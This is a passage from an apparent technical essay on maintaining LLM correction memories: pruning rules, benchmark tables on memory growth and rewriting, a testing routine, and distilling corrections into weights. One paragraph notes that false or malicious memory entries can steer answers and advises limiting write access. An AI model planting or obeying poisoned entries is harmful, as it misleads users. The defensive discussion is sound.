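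A recent agent memory, *STRATA* (2026), uses a similar idea. It links similar entries in a network and protects entries that connect two groups from deletion. The system deleted 68 entries and kept 201 both with and without this protection. Protection cut the share of deleted entries whose task type came up again from 13.2% to 4.8%, and raised the success rate from 69.8% to 72.9%. Without any deletion, the memory grew to 269 entries and the agent did worse than with either 201-entry memory.

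Deleting cases because they cause errors on a test set is riskier. Weis (2015), in *A Case Based Reasoning Approach for Answer Reranking in Question Answering*, used stored cases to judge whether candidate answers to German questions were right. When he removed cases that caused errors, accuracy rose from 59% to 87% on the questions that had guided the removal, but fell from 56% to 55% on questions he had set aside. The deletions had fitted the memory to one list of questions without improving it in general.

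### What happens as memories grow

The best measurements of memory growth come from agents that store their own past attempts. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested one agent that queried hospital records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified network attacks. Each ran on GPT-4o-mini and started with 100 to 180 examples in memory.

| What the memory kept | Hospital records (%) | Driving (%) | Network attacks (%) |
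|---|---|---|---|
| The initial examples only | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that passed a comparison with the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, without entries that had a poor record | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

The agent did worse when it stored everything than when it stored nothing new. The more closely a task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, whether or not that output was correct. If an agent copies a mistake and stores the result, it creates another wrong entry that it can copy in later tasks. A memory of corrections avoids this cycle if it contains only checked cases and none of the system's own answers.

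The last row of the table uses a simple rule. Let $F$ be the number of tasks for which the system has retrieved an entry, and $\Phi_m$ the score of the result on the $m$-th of them. The system deletes the entry if $F$ exceeds a minimum and

$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{m=1}^{F}\Phi_m \leq \beta$$

With a minimum of five tasks and a threshold $\beta$ of 0.5, the rule removes an entry that was used in eight tasks and succeeded in three, because its average is 0.375. The rule depends on reliable scores. When a language model did the scoring, the rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%.

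Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting entries that the system seldom retrieved. Together with the first rule, this cut the hospital agent's memory to 248 entries, about a quarter of its size without deletion, and accuracy stayed at 42.9%. I would be wary of using such a rule for corrections if rare questions matter, because a seldom-used case may be essential for answering one.

*Let Them Sleep* describes the same kind of failure. On one long conversation, its system attributed wrong answers to stored entries, pruned 43% of the entries, and scored 19.5 points below the baseline. Many of the questions were hard, and the entries that accompanied the wrong answers had not caused them.

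Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes keeping separate counts of successes and failures for each entry. In a simulation where each entry's real usefulness was known, the resulting ratio had a rank correlation of 0.89 with that usefulness after 10,000 tasks. These counts are easy to keep, but they record only that an entry was present when a task succeeded or failed, not whether it caused the result. Before deleting a suspect case, an operator can ask the failed questions again without it.

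Small memories may need little pruning. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) reports that pruning had a negligible effect on stores of a few hundred entries. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), having some memory helped, but whether it held 25 or 99 records made little difference.

Letting a language model rewrite the memory to tidy it can do more harm than leaving it alone. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 turn solved visual puzzles into general lessons and update them after every new puzzle. After 400 steps, they compared several ways of updating.

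| Update method | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Add lessons only | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but never rewrite them | 64.0 |
| Add lessons without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0 |
| Keep the original solutions | 76.6 |

Newer models had the same trouble when they managed their own memories. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the puzzles without a memory. With one, it peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, still above the 40% it solved without a memory. These results favour keeping each correction as its author wrote it, and deleting or replacing it only as a whole.

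### A maintenance routine

An operator can guard against most of these faults with ordinary record-keeping and testing. Each case needs some information that the model never sees.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Who added the case and who approved it | If one case is wrong, check the author's others |
| The question and wrong answer that prompted it | Test whether the correction still works |
| The source of any fact | Check whether the fact still holds |
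| The date added and a date for review | Find entries that may have expired |
| The users to whom it applies | Keep personal preferences away from other people |

Before a new case goes live, the operator asks the model the corrected question, some rewordings of it, and some similar questions whose answers should stay the same. The operator then re-runs a fixed set of ordinary questions and earlier corrections. At the price assumed for the cost estimate above, 1,000 questions of 1,000 tokens each cost $1, so the operator can afford a run after every addition. The operator should compare the answers from before and after the addition question by question. A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so the operator should repeat any question whose answer changed before attributing the change to the new case.

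Weis's result is a reason to replace part of the question set regularly and to keep another part out of all decisions about deletion. The fixed set can't cover everything users ask, so the operator should also retest the logged questions that would now receive the new case.

If a case causes harm, the operator removes it. For a memory $M$ and an added case $c$ that was not already in it,

$$(M \cup \{c\}) \setminus \{c\} = M$$

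If a case is deleted and the weights, retriever and settings stay the same, every question gets the same retrieved cases as before the case was added. A single correction made by retraining can't be undone this way. The removal is exact only if nothing derived from the case remains. A general definition that software inferred from the case, a lesson that a model rewrote to include it, or a retriever trained on it would keep some of its influence.

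False or malicious entries can steer answers the same way good corrections do, so it matters who can write to the memory. Madaan and colleagues assumed that users would not give harmful feedback, but warn that this is unlikely to hold in real use. An operator can let anyone report a mistake but allow only a few trusted people to add cases that affect everybody. Entries may also contain personal information, which is a reason to restrict who can read them and whose questions can retrieve them.

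### Moving corrections into the weights

A memory doesn't have to grow forever. Madaan and colleagues expected MemPrompt to use its memory between rounds of retraining, a week to several months apart. The stored feedback would prevent repeated mistakes until the next round, when it would become training data.

Mitchell and colleagues suggested something similar for SERAC, whose store could otherwise grow without limit. The operator would train a copy of the original model to give the same answers as the full system, including its corrections, without using the store. The operator could then empty the store and start again. They proposed this as future work and did not test it.

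Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole cycle, in which a system collects corrections from users, trains on them, clears the memory and repeats. The closest evidence comes from *Route to Remember* (2026), which compares memories stored in a model's weights with memories that a system retrieves. The weight-based method, OPSD, correctly answered 59.9% of questions about new material. For older material, correct answers fell to 39.0% and false answers rose from 33.0% to 49.8%. When the model forgot something, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of leaving the question unanswered.

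The retrieval system, MemOS, performed about as well on older material as on newer material. Across material of all ages, it scored slightly higher than OPSD (46.1% against 43.7%). But OPSD scored clearly higher on questions about conflicting memories (57.2% against 47.7%), so training may help with contradictions that a retriever handles badly.

After training a model on stored corrections, it is therefore safer for an operator to test each case before removing it from the index than to empty the memory straight away. The operator can switch the case off, ask its question and several rewordings, and remove it only if the model answers them correctly. The case can then be archived, used as a test question after each later round of training, and replayed as a training example. If the model forgets the correction, the operator can put the case back.
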